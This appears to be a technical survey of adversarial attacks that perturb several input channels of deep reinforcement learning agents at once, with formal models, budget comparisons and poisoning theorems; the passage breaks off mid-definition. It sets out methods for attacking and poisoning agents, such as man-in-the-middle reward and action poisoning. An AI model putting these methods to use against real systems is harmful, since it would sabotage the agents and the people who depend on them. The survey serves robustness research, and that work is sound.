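# Adversarial attacks that perturb several input channels of a deep reinforcement learning agent at once

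## The four channels and how an attack on each is modelled

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Deep agents can play video games and steer robots, but researchers have known since 2017 that small, deliberate disturbances can make even a well-trained agent fail.

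An attacker can perturb four channels: the observation the agent receives, the action it sends out, the reward, and the transition, which is the environment's move from one state to the next. Most studies examine single-channel attacks. A mixed attack, also called a hybrid, joint or combined attack, perturbs two or more channels in the same run. Two practical questions are whether mixed attacks do more damage than single-channel ones and whether training against them makes an agent more robust. The answers depend on what the attacker can change, when, and by how much.

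### The agent's loop

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a common test case. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a planar machine with four rigid links and three motorised joints. Its state $s_t$ at time step $t$ consists of eleven numbers, including joint angles and joint velocities. The agent's policy $\pi$ maps these numbers to an action $a_t$, one command for each motor. A physics simulator then computes the next state $s_{t+1}$ and a reward $r_t$, which is higher when the robot moves forward without falling.

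The standard formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward function. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's goal is a high expected return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

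$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

Many of the experiments train agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO collects a batch of experience and trains on it several times, making actions that did better than expected more likely. To keep each update small, it removes any gain from pushing the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

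Without an attacker, the observation in Hopper is simply the state. Each kind of attack breaks the loop at a different place.

| Channel | Normal step | Step under attack | Example in Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The policy receives $s_t$ | The policy receives a false state; the true state remains $s_t$ | A joint sensor gives a wrong angle |
| Action | The environment executes $a_t$ | The environment executes an altered action | A motor delivers the wrong torque |
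| Transition | $s_{t+1}$ follows $P(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)$ | $s_{t+1}$ follows a different distribution | Something shoves the foot, or the floor is slippery |
| Reward | The learner records $r_t$ | The learner records a false reward | A fall enters the log as a success |

The order within a step matters when one attacker controls several channels. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models an attacker who can first replace the true state, then the observation that this state produces, then the action that the agent chooses in response, and finally the reward. Replacing the true state counts as an attack on the transition channel because it has the same effect as if the transition had ended in a different state.

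### Three single-channel models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, modelled the observation channel as a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). An adversary $\nu$ replaces the state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, drawn from a permitted set $B(s)$ of nearby states. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment still moves on from $s$. Their example is a car with a GPS error: the car plans a route from where it seems to be and hits a wall next to where it is. Against a fixed policy, the value under the strongest such adversary satisfies

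$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

The policy receives the false state $\hat s$, while transitions and rewards still depend on the true state $s$. The adversary's problem is therefore an ordinary MDP in which its actions are false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Standard learning algorithms can solve it.

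The agent's problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best in every state if the policy can use only the current observation. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns nothing once the adversary swaps the observations, while a policy that picks actions at random still earns something. They also bounded the loss in value by a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities within $B(s)$. The constant is so large that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, the bound is informative only when those probabilities shift by about one per cent or less. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to train smooth policies than as a guarantee.

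For the action channel, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined the noisy-action robust MDP (NR-MDP). The agent chooses $a$, the adversary chooses $\bar a$, and the environment executes $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$. The adversary has no influence at $\alpha = 0$ and full control at $\alpha = 1$. In a related model, the probabilistic-action robust MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. Tessler and colleagues compare the noisy model to a constant interfering force and the probabilistic model to a sudden push. The probabilistic model always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas in the noisy model the agent may need to randomise.

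Later work sometimes changes the formula. *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Erdem and Üre, 2025) combines the observation and action models in an Action and State-Adversarial MDP (ASA-MDP) and defines the executed action as $a + \eta\bar a$. This leaves the agent's own action at full strength, whereas the original formula multiplies it by $1-\alpha$, so an attack strength of 0.2 describes different attacks in the two papers.

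The transition channel has the oldest model. In 2005 two papers set out the robust MDP, in which the agent knows only that the true transition function lies in some set $\mathcal P$, and plans for the worst member:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal P} \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Iyengar (2005) attached a set of possible transition distributions to each state and action, and El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) treated uncertain transition matrices. For a robot, the set might cover a range of masses or friction coefficients. The agent always sees the true state, but its action might normally have produced a different one. To make the problem tractable, theorists usually assume rectangularity. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a rectangular set as one that splits into separate parts for each state, or for each state and action, so that the worst case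 in one part does not constrain the worst case in another. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how this assumption lets classical fixed-point algorithms find optimal policies, and treats the problem as a two-player game.

The border between the action and transition channels depends partly on how a disturbance is modelled, so the same disturbance can count as an attack on one channel or two. Tessler and colleagues proved that their probabilistic-action model is a special case of a robust MDP, with a matching set of transition and reward functions. They also note that extra weight on a robot resembles an adversary pushing against its movements.

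Observation and action attacks are also closely related. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, pointed out that both amount to replacing the agent's policy with a worse one. However, a false observation can only produce behaviour that the policy already has for some state in $B(s)$, while an action attack can produce commands that the policy would not give for any of those states.

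### Test time, training time and the special case of rewards

A test-time attack, or evasion attack, targets an agent whose policy is already trained and fixed. In an example from *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019), an attacker alters some pixels in the video game Pong, and the agent moves its paddle down when it would otherwise have moved up. Poisoning happens during training and changes the policy the agent learns. Some attackers only want the agent to learn a bad policy, as in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Others, as in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), tamper with rewards or transitions so that the agent learns a specific policy the attacker has chosen.

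If the agent learns from a stored data set, the attacker can see all the data before altering any of it. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the harder online case, in which the attacker must corrupt each reward as it arrives. For poisoning beyond rewards alone, *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists earlier work on transitions, on rewards and transitions together, on actions, and on whole records of observation, action and reward.

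Attacks on observations, actions and transitions can do harm during or after training, but attacks on rewards matter mainly during training. In Grand-Clément's formal definition, a policy takes in the history of states and actions and gives a probability for each action, so rewards are not among its inputs. If an attacker falsifies only the rewards after training, the agent receives the same observations, takes the same actions and passes through the same states. Its true return does not change, although the falsified scores would mislead anyone reading them. Adding false rewards to a mixed attack on a fixed policy therefore does no further damage.

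The exception is an agent that still uses rewards after deployment, either to keep updating its policy or to learn in context. In the second case, a transformer network adapts its behaviour based on a record of recent actions and rewards, without changing its weights. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies in-context learners, which an attacker can still influence by corrupting rewards at test time.

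### What the attacker knows and how much it may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the agent's policy, including its network parameters. In a black-box attack, it can only watch the agent run, and grey-box attacks lie in between. White-box access doesn't have to include knowledge of the environment. For example, Sun and colleagues give their attacker the policy but not the transition function.

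Every attack model also needs a perturbation budget, since an attacker without limits could trivially ruin any agent. The usual budget is a norm ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the true input. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no single entry may move by more than $\epsilon$. A single $\epsilon$ suits images, whose pixels share a scale, but a robot's observations can combine positions, angles and torques, so *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) sets a separate limit for each entry. Setting the budget is harder in a mixed attack, where the channels may have separate budgets or share one.

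Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box method for finding a harmful perturbation within a budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it on image classifiers. Starting from an input $x$ with correct label $y$, it repeats the step

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \beta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\big)$$

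Here $L$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $\beta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the permitted ball. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version. In an attack on a reinforcement learning agent, $x$ is the observation, and the loss may measure how far the action shifts or how much value the agent loses.

PGD on its own treats each time step separately, which is a serious limitation here. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic because they may spoil the best action now, while a stronger adversary steers the agent into a trap over many steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, instead trained a neural network as the adversary. It treats the agent as part of its environment and needs no gradients from it. Their results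 show that a policy that survives random noise, or even a step-by-step attack, may still be far from robust. An undefended Hopper agent averaged a return of 3,167 without attack. At an observation budget of 0.075, random noise cut this to 2,101, an attack that maximises the change in each action cut it to 1,410, and the learned adversary cut it to 636. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the learned adversary made the agent move backwards, for a return of −872.

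### Adversarial training and the single-channel defences

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss and the trainer minimises that maximum. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead maximises its return over policies while the adversary minimises it over permitted perturbations. In practice, the trainer usually alternates between the two, updating one for a while with the other fixed.

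The method did not carry over easily from image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that simply adding attacked observations to the training data often made learning unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. In one early attempt they cite, training raised an agent's Pong score under attack from −21 to only −5, on a scale from −21 to +21.

Four later methods serve as baselines in research on mixed attacks:

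- ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, trains the agent and a learned observation adversary in turns.
- PA-AD training, from Sun and colleagues, uses an observation adversary in which a learned "director" picks the direction in which to push the agent's policy and an "actor" computes the false observation that pushes it that way.
- Action-robust training, from Tessler and colleagues, has the agent learn while an adversary supplies part of each executed action, or occasionally all of it.
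- RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), from Pinto and colleagues, trains the agent against an adversary that applies physical forces to chosen points, such as Hopper's foot.

Versions of ATLA differ greatly in strength, so a new defence reported to beat "ATLA" may have beaten a weak version or a strong one. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions and recorded the lowest return of each under six kinds of attack. On Ant, the lowest return was 33 for the basic version and 3,765 for a version with a memory of past observations and an added penalty on abrupt changes in the policy.

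*Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that RARL's adversary can learn faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites RARL's difficulty converging even on simple linear problems with quadratic costs. A RARL agent may therefore do badly against a mixed attack because its training went wrong, rather than because it trained on only one channel.

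## Formal models of mixed attacks, and when mixing should matter

Unlike a single-channel model, a model of a mixed attack has to specify the order in which the perturbations arrive within a time step, what the adversary knows when it chooses each one, and whether each channel has its own limit or all of them share one. Published models differ on these points, and the differences affect how much more damage an adversary can do by mixing.

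### One adversary for observations and actions

Erdem and Üre define the ASA-MDP as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Formally it is a tuple $(S, A_p, A_a, P, R, \gamma, B_s, B_a)$. $A_p$ and $A_a$ are the action sets of the agent and the adversary, while $B_s$ and $B_a$ contain the false states and altered actions that the adversary may produce. A time step runs as follows:

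1. The adversary sees the true state $s_t$ and chooses a pair $(\bar a^s_t, \bar a^a_t)$, one part for each channel.
2. The agent receives the false state $\tilde s_t = s_t(1 + \kappa \bar a^s_t)$.
3. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ on the basis of $\tilde s_t$.
4. The environment executes $\tilde a_t = a_t + \eta \bar a^a_t$.
5. The reward and the next state follow from the true state $s_t$ and the executed action $\tilde a_t$.

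The parameters $\kappa$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the attack on each channel. Clipping keeps the false state within $\epsilon_s$ of the true one and the executed action within $\epsilon_a$ of the chosen one, so the channels have separate caps. For a deterministic policy, putting the stages together gives

$$r_t = R\big(s_t,\; \pi(s_t(1+\kappa \bar a^s_t)) + \eta \bar a^a_t\big)$$

As in the SA-MDP, the false state affects the reward and the next state only through the action.

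The model reduces to the observation-only SA-MDP when $\eta = 0$, to the action-only NR-MDP when $\kappa = 0$, and to an ordinary MDP when both are zero. The first two reductions are loose, because the action part uses Erdem and Üre's own additive version of the NR-MDP and the observation part is one particular SA-MDP, in which the perturbation is proportional to the state. If $\kappa = 0.1$ and the adversary's output lies between −1 and 1, a state entry of 0.8 can move by 0.08, an entry of 0.05 by only 0.005, and an entry of zero not at all. Erdem and Üre chose this proportional form because sensors often have scaling errors, whereas an attacker on a motor would typically add a signal to the command.

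They also state that the ASA-MDP keeps the equilibrium guarantees of zero-sum Markov games, in which stationary policies, those that depend only on the current state, are enough. The standard guarantees apply when both players see the state, but in the ASA-MDP only the adversary does. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that the observation-only game may have no optimal memoryless policy, and adding a second channel does not remove that difficulty. In practice, Erdem and Üre's ASA-PPO algorithm trains the two sides in turns and looks only for a local saddle point, where neither side can gain from a small change to its policy.

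### Teams of agents

*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) extends the idea to several agents that share a reward. Its state-action-adversarial Markov game adds a perturbation $\delta_s$ to the state the agents observe and $\delta_a$ to their joint action, with $\|\delta_s\|_p \le \varepsilon_s$ and $\|\delta_a\|_q \le \varepsilon_a$. The agents compute $a' = \mu(s + \delta_s)$, the environment executes $a'' = a' + \delta_a$, and the next state depends on the true state $s$ and on $a''$. Each perturbation again has its own cap, and the two norms may differ.

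Finding the best attack over a whole episode is intractable in this game, so Guo and colleagues replace it with a problem for a single time step:

$$(\delta_s^*, \delta_a^*) = \arg\min_{\delta_s,\, \delta_a} Q\big(s+\delta_s,\; \mu(s+\delta_s)+\delta_a\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the critic, a network that estimates future reward. Their SAJA algorithm simplifies further by choosing $\delta_s$ first and then $\delta_a$. Either simplification can miss the strongest attack. A single-step attack is myopic, and the false state that does the most harm alone may not be the one that does the most harm when combined with an altered action. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the single-step attack and the best attack is bounded if the critic is accurate. How useful this guarantee is depends on the size of the bound, because bounded rewards and discounting already keep the gap between any two attacks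 finite.

The formula also doesn't match the game, because it evaluates the critic at the false state while the environment transitions from the true one. The attacker may therefore look for a state that would be bad for the team if it were real, when it needs one that makes the team act badly in the true state.

The more recent *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate attackers for observations and actions. Its model is based on the decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of a team whose members each see only part of the state. The observation attacker corrupts what the agents see. The action attacker then receives the true state and the team's chosen actions, and outputs the actions that the environment executes. This gives the action attacker an advantage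 over the ASA-MDP adversary, which chooses both perturbations before the agent acts. The advantage matters when the agent's policy is random, because the action attacker can respond to the action the agent actually chose.

Lee and colleagues proved that for any given pair of attackers, there is an ordinary Dec-POMDP in which every team policy has the same value as it does under attack. This Dec-POMDP incorporates the perturbations into its observations, transitions and rewards, and its state also records the last executed action. Standard algorithms can therefore train a team against a mixed attack without modification, as long as the attackers stay fixed. If the attackers adapt during training, the equivalent Dec-POMDP changes too.

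### Several disturbances within one transition

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, list five elements of a time step that an adversary can perturb: the observation, the action, the current state after the agent has decided, the transition function, and the next state before the agent decides again. Their survey combines the last four in a single transition:

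1. The agent receives a true observation $x_t$ of the state $s_t$ and chooses $a_t$.
2. An action adversary changes $a_t$ to $a'_t$, and a current-state adversary moves the environment from $s_t$ to $\tilde s_t$. Both know the state, the observation and the chosen action.
3. A transition adversary, which sees $\tilde s_t$ and $a'_t$, replaces the normal transition function with an altered one, which produces $\tilde s_{t+1}$.
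4. A next-state adversary moves the environment from $\tilde s_{t+1}$ to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent observes the result truthfully.

Three of these adversaries act on the transition channel and one acts on the action channel, so this is a mixed attack on two channels. Schott and colleagues leave the observation unperturbed in the combined transition, although their general notation allows for an observation adversary. They leave out rewards altogether.

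Their driving example shows why timing matters. After a car decides to change lanes, a current-state adversary moves the surrounding cars before the manoeuvre begins, so the car acts on outdated information. An observation attack has a similar effect, but it changes the car's reading instead of the traffic itself. A next-state adversary moves the surrounding cars once the manoeuvre is over, so the car can see the new traffic and respond.

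### The attacker's problem as an MDP

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* covers all four channels at once. It treats the victim and the environment as one larger environment, the meta-MDP, in which the attacker acts. It divides each time step into four subtimes, and the meta-state records what has happened so far in the step.

| Subtime | Attacker sees | Attacker chooses | What follows |
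|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State $s$ | New state $s^\dagger \in B(s)$ | The environment generates an observation $o$ |
| 2 | $s^\dagger, o$ | False observation $o^\dagger \in B(s^\dagger,o)$ | The victim chooses an action $a$ |
| 3 | $s^\dagger, o^\dagger, a$ | Altered action $a^\dagger \in B(s^\dagger,o^\dagger,a)$ | The environment generates a reward $r$ |
| 4 | $s^\dagger, o^\dagger, a^\dagger, r$ | False reward $r^\dagger \in B(s^\dagger,o^\dagger,a^\dagger,r)$ | The environment moves to its next state |

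The sets $B$ contain the manipulations that are physically possible or likely to escape detection. The attacker receives a reward $g(s^\dagger, a^\dagger, r^\dagger)$ only at the fourth subtime. The discount factor per subtime is $\gamma^{1/4}$, so four subtimes are discounted as one ordinary step. An attacker who only wants to do damage uses $g = -r$. An attacker who wants the victim to follow a target policy can receive a reward of 1 whenever the action matches that policy.

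Any optimal policy for the meta-MDP is an optimal attack. If the environment is finite and its rewards take finitely many values, an attacker can compute such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the environment. Dividing the step into subtimes also keeps the attacker's problem linear when the victim's policy and the transition function are both linear, because each subtime involves only one of them. The usual observation-attack MDP multiplies the two together.

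Shrinking a channel's set $B$ to the single unaltered element switches that channel off. Every single-channel attack is therefore a special case of the mixed attack, so the optimal mixed attack does at least as much damage as the optimal attack on any one of its channels, provided each channel keeps the same limits.

The choice of $g$ needs some care when the attacker can perturb rewards. With $g = -r$, the attacker gets credit for false rewards even when the policy is fixed and false rewards cannot harm it.

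The victim's problem is much harder than the attacker's. If observation attacks are possible, computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. If the victim sees the true state and the attacker is purely adversarial, the victim can compute an optimal defence against any mixture of state, action and reward attacks in polynomial time, again with finitely many reward values. The difficulty of computing a defence therefore depends more on whether the attacker controls observations than on how many channels it controls.

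### How the channels overlap

Consider a trained agent whose policy uses only the current observation. Let $\nu_s(\hat s \mid s)$ be the probability that the adversary shows $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$, and $\nu_a(\tilde a \mid s, a)$ the probability that it turns action $a$ into $\tilde a$. From the environment's side, the agent now follows the policy

$$\tilde\pi(\tilde a \mid s) = \sum_{\hat s} \nu_s(\hat s \mid s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, \nu_a(\tilde a \mid s, a)$$

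A mixed attack on observations and actions thus amounts to replacing $\pi$ with $\tilde\pi$. This extends what Sun and colleagues showed for each channel separately. They proved that the set of policies an observation attacker can produce within its budget always has a worst policy on its outer boundary, so the attacker should pick a direction and push the policy as far that way as the budget allows. They suggested a hybrid attack, in which one director guides both observation and action perturbations, but left it to future work.

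For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, the attacks differ only in which actions they can bring about in state $s$:

- An observation attack can produce $\pi(\hat s)$ for any permitted false state $\hat s$.
- An action attack can produce $\pi(s) + \delta$ for any $\delta$ within the action cap.
- A mixed attack can produce $\pi(\hat s) + \delta$ for any permitted pair.

If the action attacker has no cap, it can already produce every action, so adding observation attacks gains nothing. Mixing matters only if it lets the attacker produce new actions that lead to much lower returns.

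Transition attacks include action attacks. Any rule for altering actions is equivalent to the transition function $\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} \nu_a(\tilde a \mid s,a)\, P(s' \mid s, \tilde a)$. The reverse doesn't hold, since a transition attacker can put a robot somewhere that no motor command would take it. Reproducing an action attack also requires changing the reward, which is why the robust MDP that Tessler and colleagues matched to their action model varies both the transition and reward functions.

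A small experiment in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates both points. The victim crosses a 10 × 10 grid in at most 20 steps, earning 1 for each step at the goal and losing 20 each time it enters a lava cell. It scores 3 without an attack. An attacker who can act only in two corner regions reduces the score to −160 by altering actions, to −100 by falsifying observations and to 0 by moving the victim directly. The action attacker can force any move, while the observation attacker can induce only moves that the policy makes somewhere on the grid. Moving the victim does the least harm, although it looks like the most powerful attack. The paper attributes this to the victim leaving the lava immediately after being dropped there. The result also fits the model's reward rule, which depends on the current state and action, so placing the victim in lava need not bring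 the same penalty as making it step in. The experiment does not test attacks that combine these channels.

### Where the overlap breaks down

The inclusions hold for attackers without limits, but real budgets can reverse them. If a policy reacts strongly to its input, a small false reading can change the command by more than the action cap allows. If the policy barely reacts, the action attacker can produce commands that no permitted false reading would cause. Neither set of reachable actions then contains the other, so a mixed attack could achieve more than either attack alone.

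The equivalence also fails when the agent has memory. If an agent averages its last four observations, each false reading affects four decisions, while an altered action affects only one command. The attacker then has to account for the agent's memory when planning. The meta-MDP can handle this by adding the remembered history to the meta-state, but a policy table over the last $h$ observations needs up to $|O|^h$ rows.

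*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent that remembers past observations can detect patterns in the falsified ones and earn more reward than any memoryless policy. By the same reasoning, an agent that remembers its last command might notice that the next state doesn't fit it. An attacker who controls both channels could alter the command and then falsify the next observation to hide the change. Memoryless models can't represent this possible advantage of mixing.

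When the agent is still learning, an attack on one channel can have the effect of an attack on another. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) considers an agent that estimates the transition function from its own experience. If an attacker falsifies the observed states, the agent learns a false transition function and plans with it, even though the attacker neither changes the real transitions nor needs to know them. Altered actions cause a related problem, because a learner that records the action it chose, rather than the one executed, will credit the outcome to the wrong action. Theorists therefore model poisoning separately, for example with a man-in-the-middle attacker who sits between the learner and the environment.

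### A worked example

A one-step problem is enough to show when mixing helps. The state is a number $s$, the ideal action is $-2s$, and the cost is the squared difference between the executed action and the ideal one. The policy plays −2 times its observation, so it is perfect without an attack. The adversary adds $d_s$ to the observation and $d_a$ to the action. The executed action is $-2(s + d_s) + d_a$, which gives

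$$\text{cost} = (-2d_s + d_a)^2 = 4d_s^2 + d_a^2 - 4d_s d_a$$

Suppose the perturbation to each channel is capped at 0.1. Perturbing only the observation gives a cost of 0.04, and perturbing only the action gives 0.01. When both are perturbed, the cost also depends on the final term, $-4d_sd_a$. If the perturbations have opposite signs, the errors add up and the cost is 0.09. If they have the same sign, the errors partly cancel and the cost is 0.01, less than from perturbing the observation alone. If the signs are random, the final term averages to zero and the average cost is 0.05, the sum of the two single-channel costs.

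| Limit on the adversary | Observation only | Action only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per channel, coordinated signs | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 per channel, random signs | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 on average |
| Shared, $\lvert d_s\rvert + \lvert d_a\rvert \le 0.2$ | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.09 for an even split |
| Shared, $\sqrt{d_s^2 + d_a^2} \le 0.2$ | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 for the best mix |
| 0.1 per channel, cost cannot exceed 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

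Under the shared limit on $|d_s| + |d_a|$, the best attack perturbs only the observation, because each unit of perturbation there moves the action twice as far as a unit applied to the action directly. Under the Euclidean limit, the best attack perturbs both channels, with $d_s \approx 0.18$ and $d_a \approx -0.09$, because a small reduction in the observation perturbation allows a comparatively large action perturbation.

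The example also shows the problem with evaluating the critic at the false state, as the single-step formula of Guo and colleagues does. This policy chooses the best action for whatever state it sees, so the critic assigns a cost of zero to every false observation, and the attacker has no basis for choosing among them. SAJA can avoid this problem because its objective also includes a term for how far the action moves.

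### Three meanings of "worse"

The table supports three different claims, and papers often run them together under the statement that mixed attacks are worse.

A mixed attack can be **worse than either part**, as in the first row, where 0.09 exceeds both 0.04 and 0.01. With separate caps this is a weak claim, because an optimal adversary with access to both channels can always match the stronger part by leaving the other channel alone. A tie usually means that one channel had already done all the harm available. If a mixed attack does less damage than one of its parts, the adversary has coordinated badly, as in the same-sign case. This can easily happen with a learned adversary, because controlling more channels gives it a larger space to search.

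**Superadditive damage.** The coordinated attack is also superadditive, since its cost of 0.09 exceeds 0.05, the sum of the costs of the two separate attacks. This result depends on measuring damage by squared error. With absolute error, the costs would be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the attack would be exactly additive. Superadditivity also doesn't show that the two channels interact in a special way, because doubling the observation perturbation alone from 0.1 to 0.2 more than doubles the squared cost, from 0.04 to 0.16.

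Thresholds can make the effect larger or remove it. Suppose a robot falls when its action error exceeds 0.25. The observation attack alone produces an error of 0.2 and the action attack 0.1, so the robot falls only when they are combined, for an error of 0.3. If the threshold is 0.15 instead, the observation attack is enough and mixing adds nothing. Mixing should therefore matter most when each attack is too weak to succeed alone. Guo and colleagues built SAJA on the basic PGD method partly for a similar reason, since stronger single-channel attacks can cause a "saturation effect" that hides any benefit from combining them.

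The claim that a mixed attack is **worse at equal total budget** is the most demanding, because splitting a given budget across channels must do more damage than using it all on one. The claim fails in the third row of the table and holds in the fourth, although both rows have the same policy and cost.

The closest formal results come from image classification. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied an attacker who uses a fraction $\beta$ of the budget for one type of perturbation and $1-\beta$ for another. For a linear classifier and two kinds of pixel noise measured by different norms, they proved that such a mixture is no stronger than choosing the better single type for each image. The third row of the table follows the same logic, because a split can only average between the two extremes when the error is linear in the perturbations.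 But they also proved, in a simple statistical model, that combining noise with small rotations and shifts of the image beats either type alone, even for linear classifiers. All these perturbations change the same input image, so the results are only an analogy for mixed attacks on agents.

Nonlinearity can produce the same reversal in the worked example. Suppose the policy limits its output so that a false observation cannot shift the action by more than 0.2. Under the shared limit $|d_s| + |d_a| \le 0.2$, using the whole budget on either channel now causes a loss of 0.04. An even split causes a loss of 0.09, because perturbing the observation by 0.1 is already enough to shift the action by the full 0.2. Mixing at a fixed budget therefore helps the attacker when each channel has diminishing returns.

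### What counts as an equal budget

Budgets are difficult to compare across channels because the channels have different units. If the observation in the example is a distance in metres and the action is a force in newtons, the observation is the better target under the shared limit of 0.2. If force is instead measured in units of ten newtons, the same limit allows a perturbation of 2 newtons. Attacking only the action then causes a loss of 4, compared with 0.16 for the observation, so the action becomes the better target even though the agent is physically unchanged.

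Scaling every input to the range from −1 to 1 removes the units but does not make the budgets equal. In one of the games that Guo and colleagues use, each agent has 16 observation entries and 2 action entries, so a cap of 0.1 per entry allows a Euclidean perturbation of up to 0.4 on the observation but only about 0.14 on the action. Lee and colleagues measure their observation attack by the number of entries it sets to zero, which has no obvious equivalent in units of action.

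One workable convention, from Tramèr and Boneh, is to express each perturbation as a fraction of its own cap and require the fractions to add up to one. This avoids adding metres to newtons, but the result still depends on how the experimenter chose the caps. One remedy is to set the caps so that each attack alone does the same damage. In the worked example, a cap of 0.1 on the observation and 0.2 on the action each give a cost of 0.04, and so does every split with opposite signs. In a real agent, any excess over the single-attack cost would indicate a gain from mixing rather than from a larger allowance.

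The right convention also depends on what constrains the attacker. If separate alarms monitor the sensors and the motors, an attacker can stay just below both thresholds, so separate caps describe the threat accurately. If one detector adds up anomalies across the whole system, the channels should share a budget. The meta-MDP can represent a shared limit on observations and actions within a time step when the true state is fully observable, because the attacker can calculate how far it has perturbed the observation before choosing the action. A limit over a whole episode would require a running total of the perturbations in the meta-state.

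Most experiments give the mixed adversary the full cap on every channel. Erdem and Üre acknowledge that their mixed adversaries had larger total budgets than the single-channel ones. Such a comparison can show that a mixed attack does more damage than either single-channel attack, and possibly more than the sum of the two, but not that mixing does more damage for the same budget. Guo and colleagues come closer to an equal-budget claim, reporting that SAJA matches the impact of single-channel attacks with smaller, stealthier perturbations. Judging this claim requires knowing how they weighed a smaller perturbation on one channel against an additional one on the other.

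## Theorems on poisoning rewards and actions together

Comparisons of damage depend on how the experimenter sets the budgets. A stricter test of combining channels is whether it lets an attacker reach a goal that no single-channel attack can reach. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest proof that it does, for an attacker that uses poisoning to teach the learner a target policy.

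### A man in the middle

The learner plays $T$ episodes of $N$ steps each in a finite MDP that it does not know. At each step it sees the true state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. The man-in-the-middle attacker may replace $a$ with another available action $a^o$. The environment pays a reward and moves to a new state according to $a^o$. Before the reward reaches the learner, the attacker may also add a false amount $c$, so the learner receives

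$$r^o(s,a) = r(s,a^o) + c$$

The learner does not know about the attacker and credits both the reward and the next state to $a$.

The attacker's target policy $\pi^+$ names one action for every state and step. Let $\tilde V_h^\pi(s)$ be the expected sum of the reported rewards from step $h$ to the end of the episode under policy $\pi$. The attacker's goal is that, for every step, state and policy,

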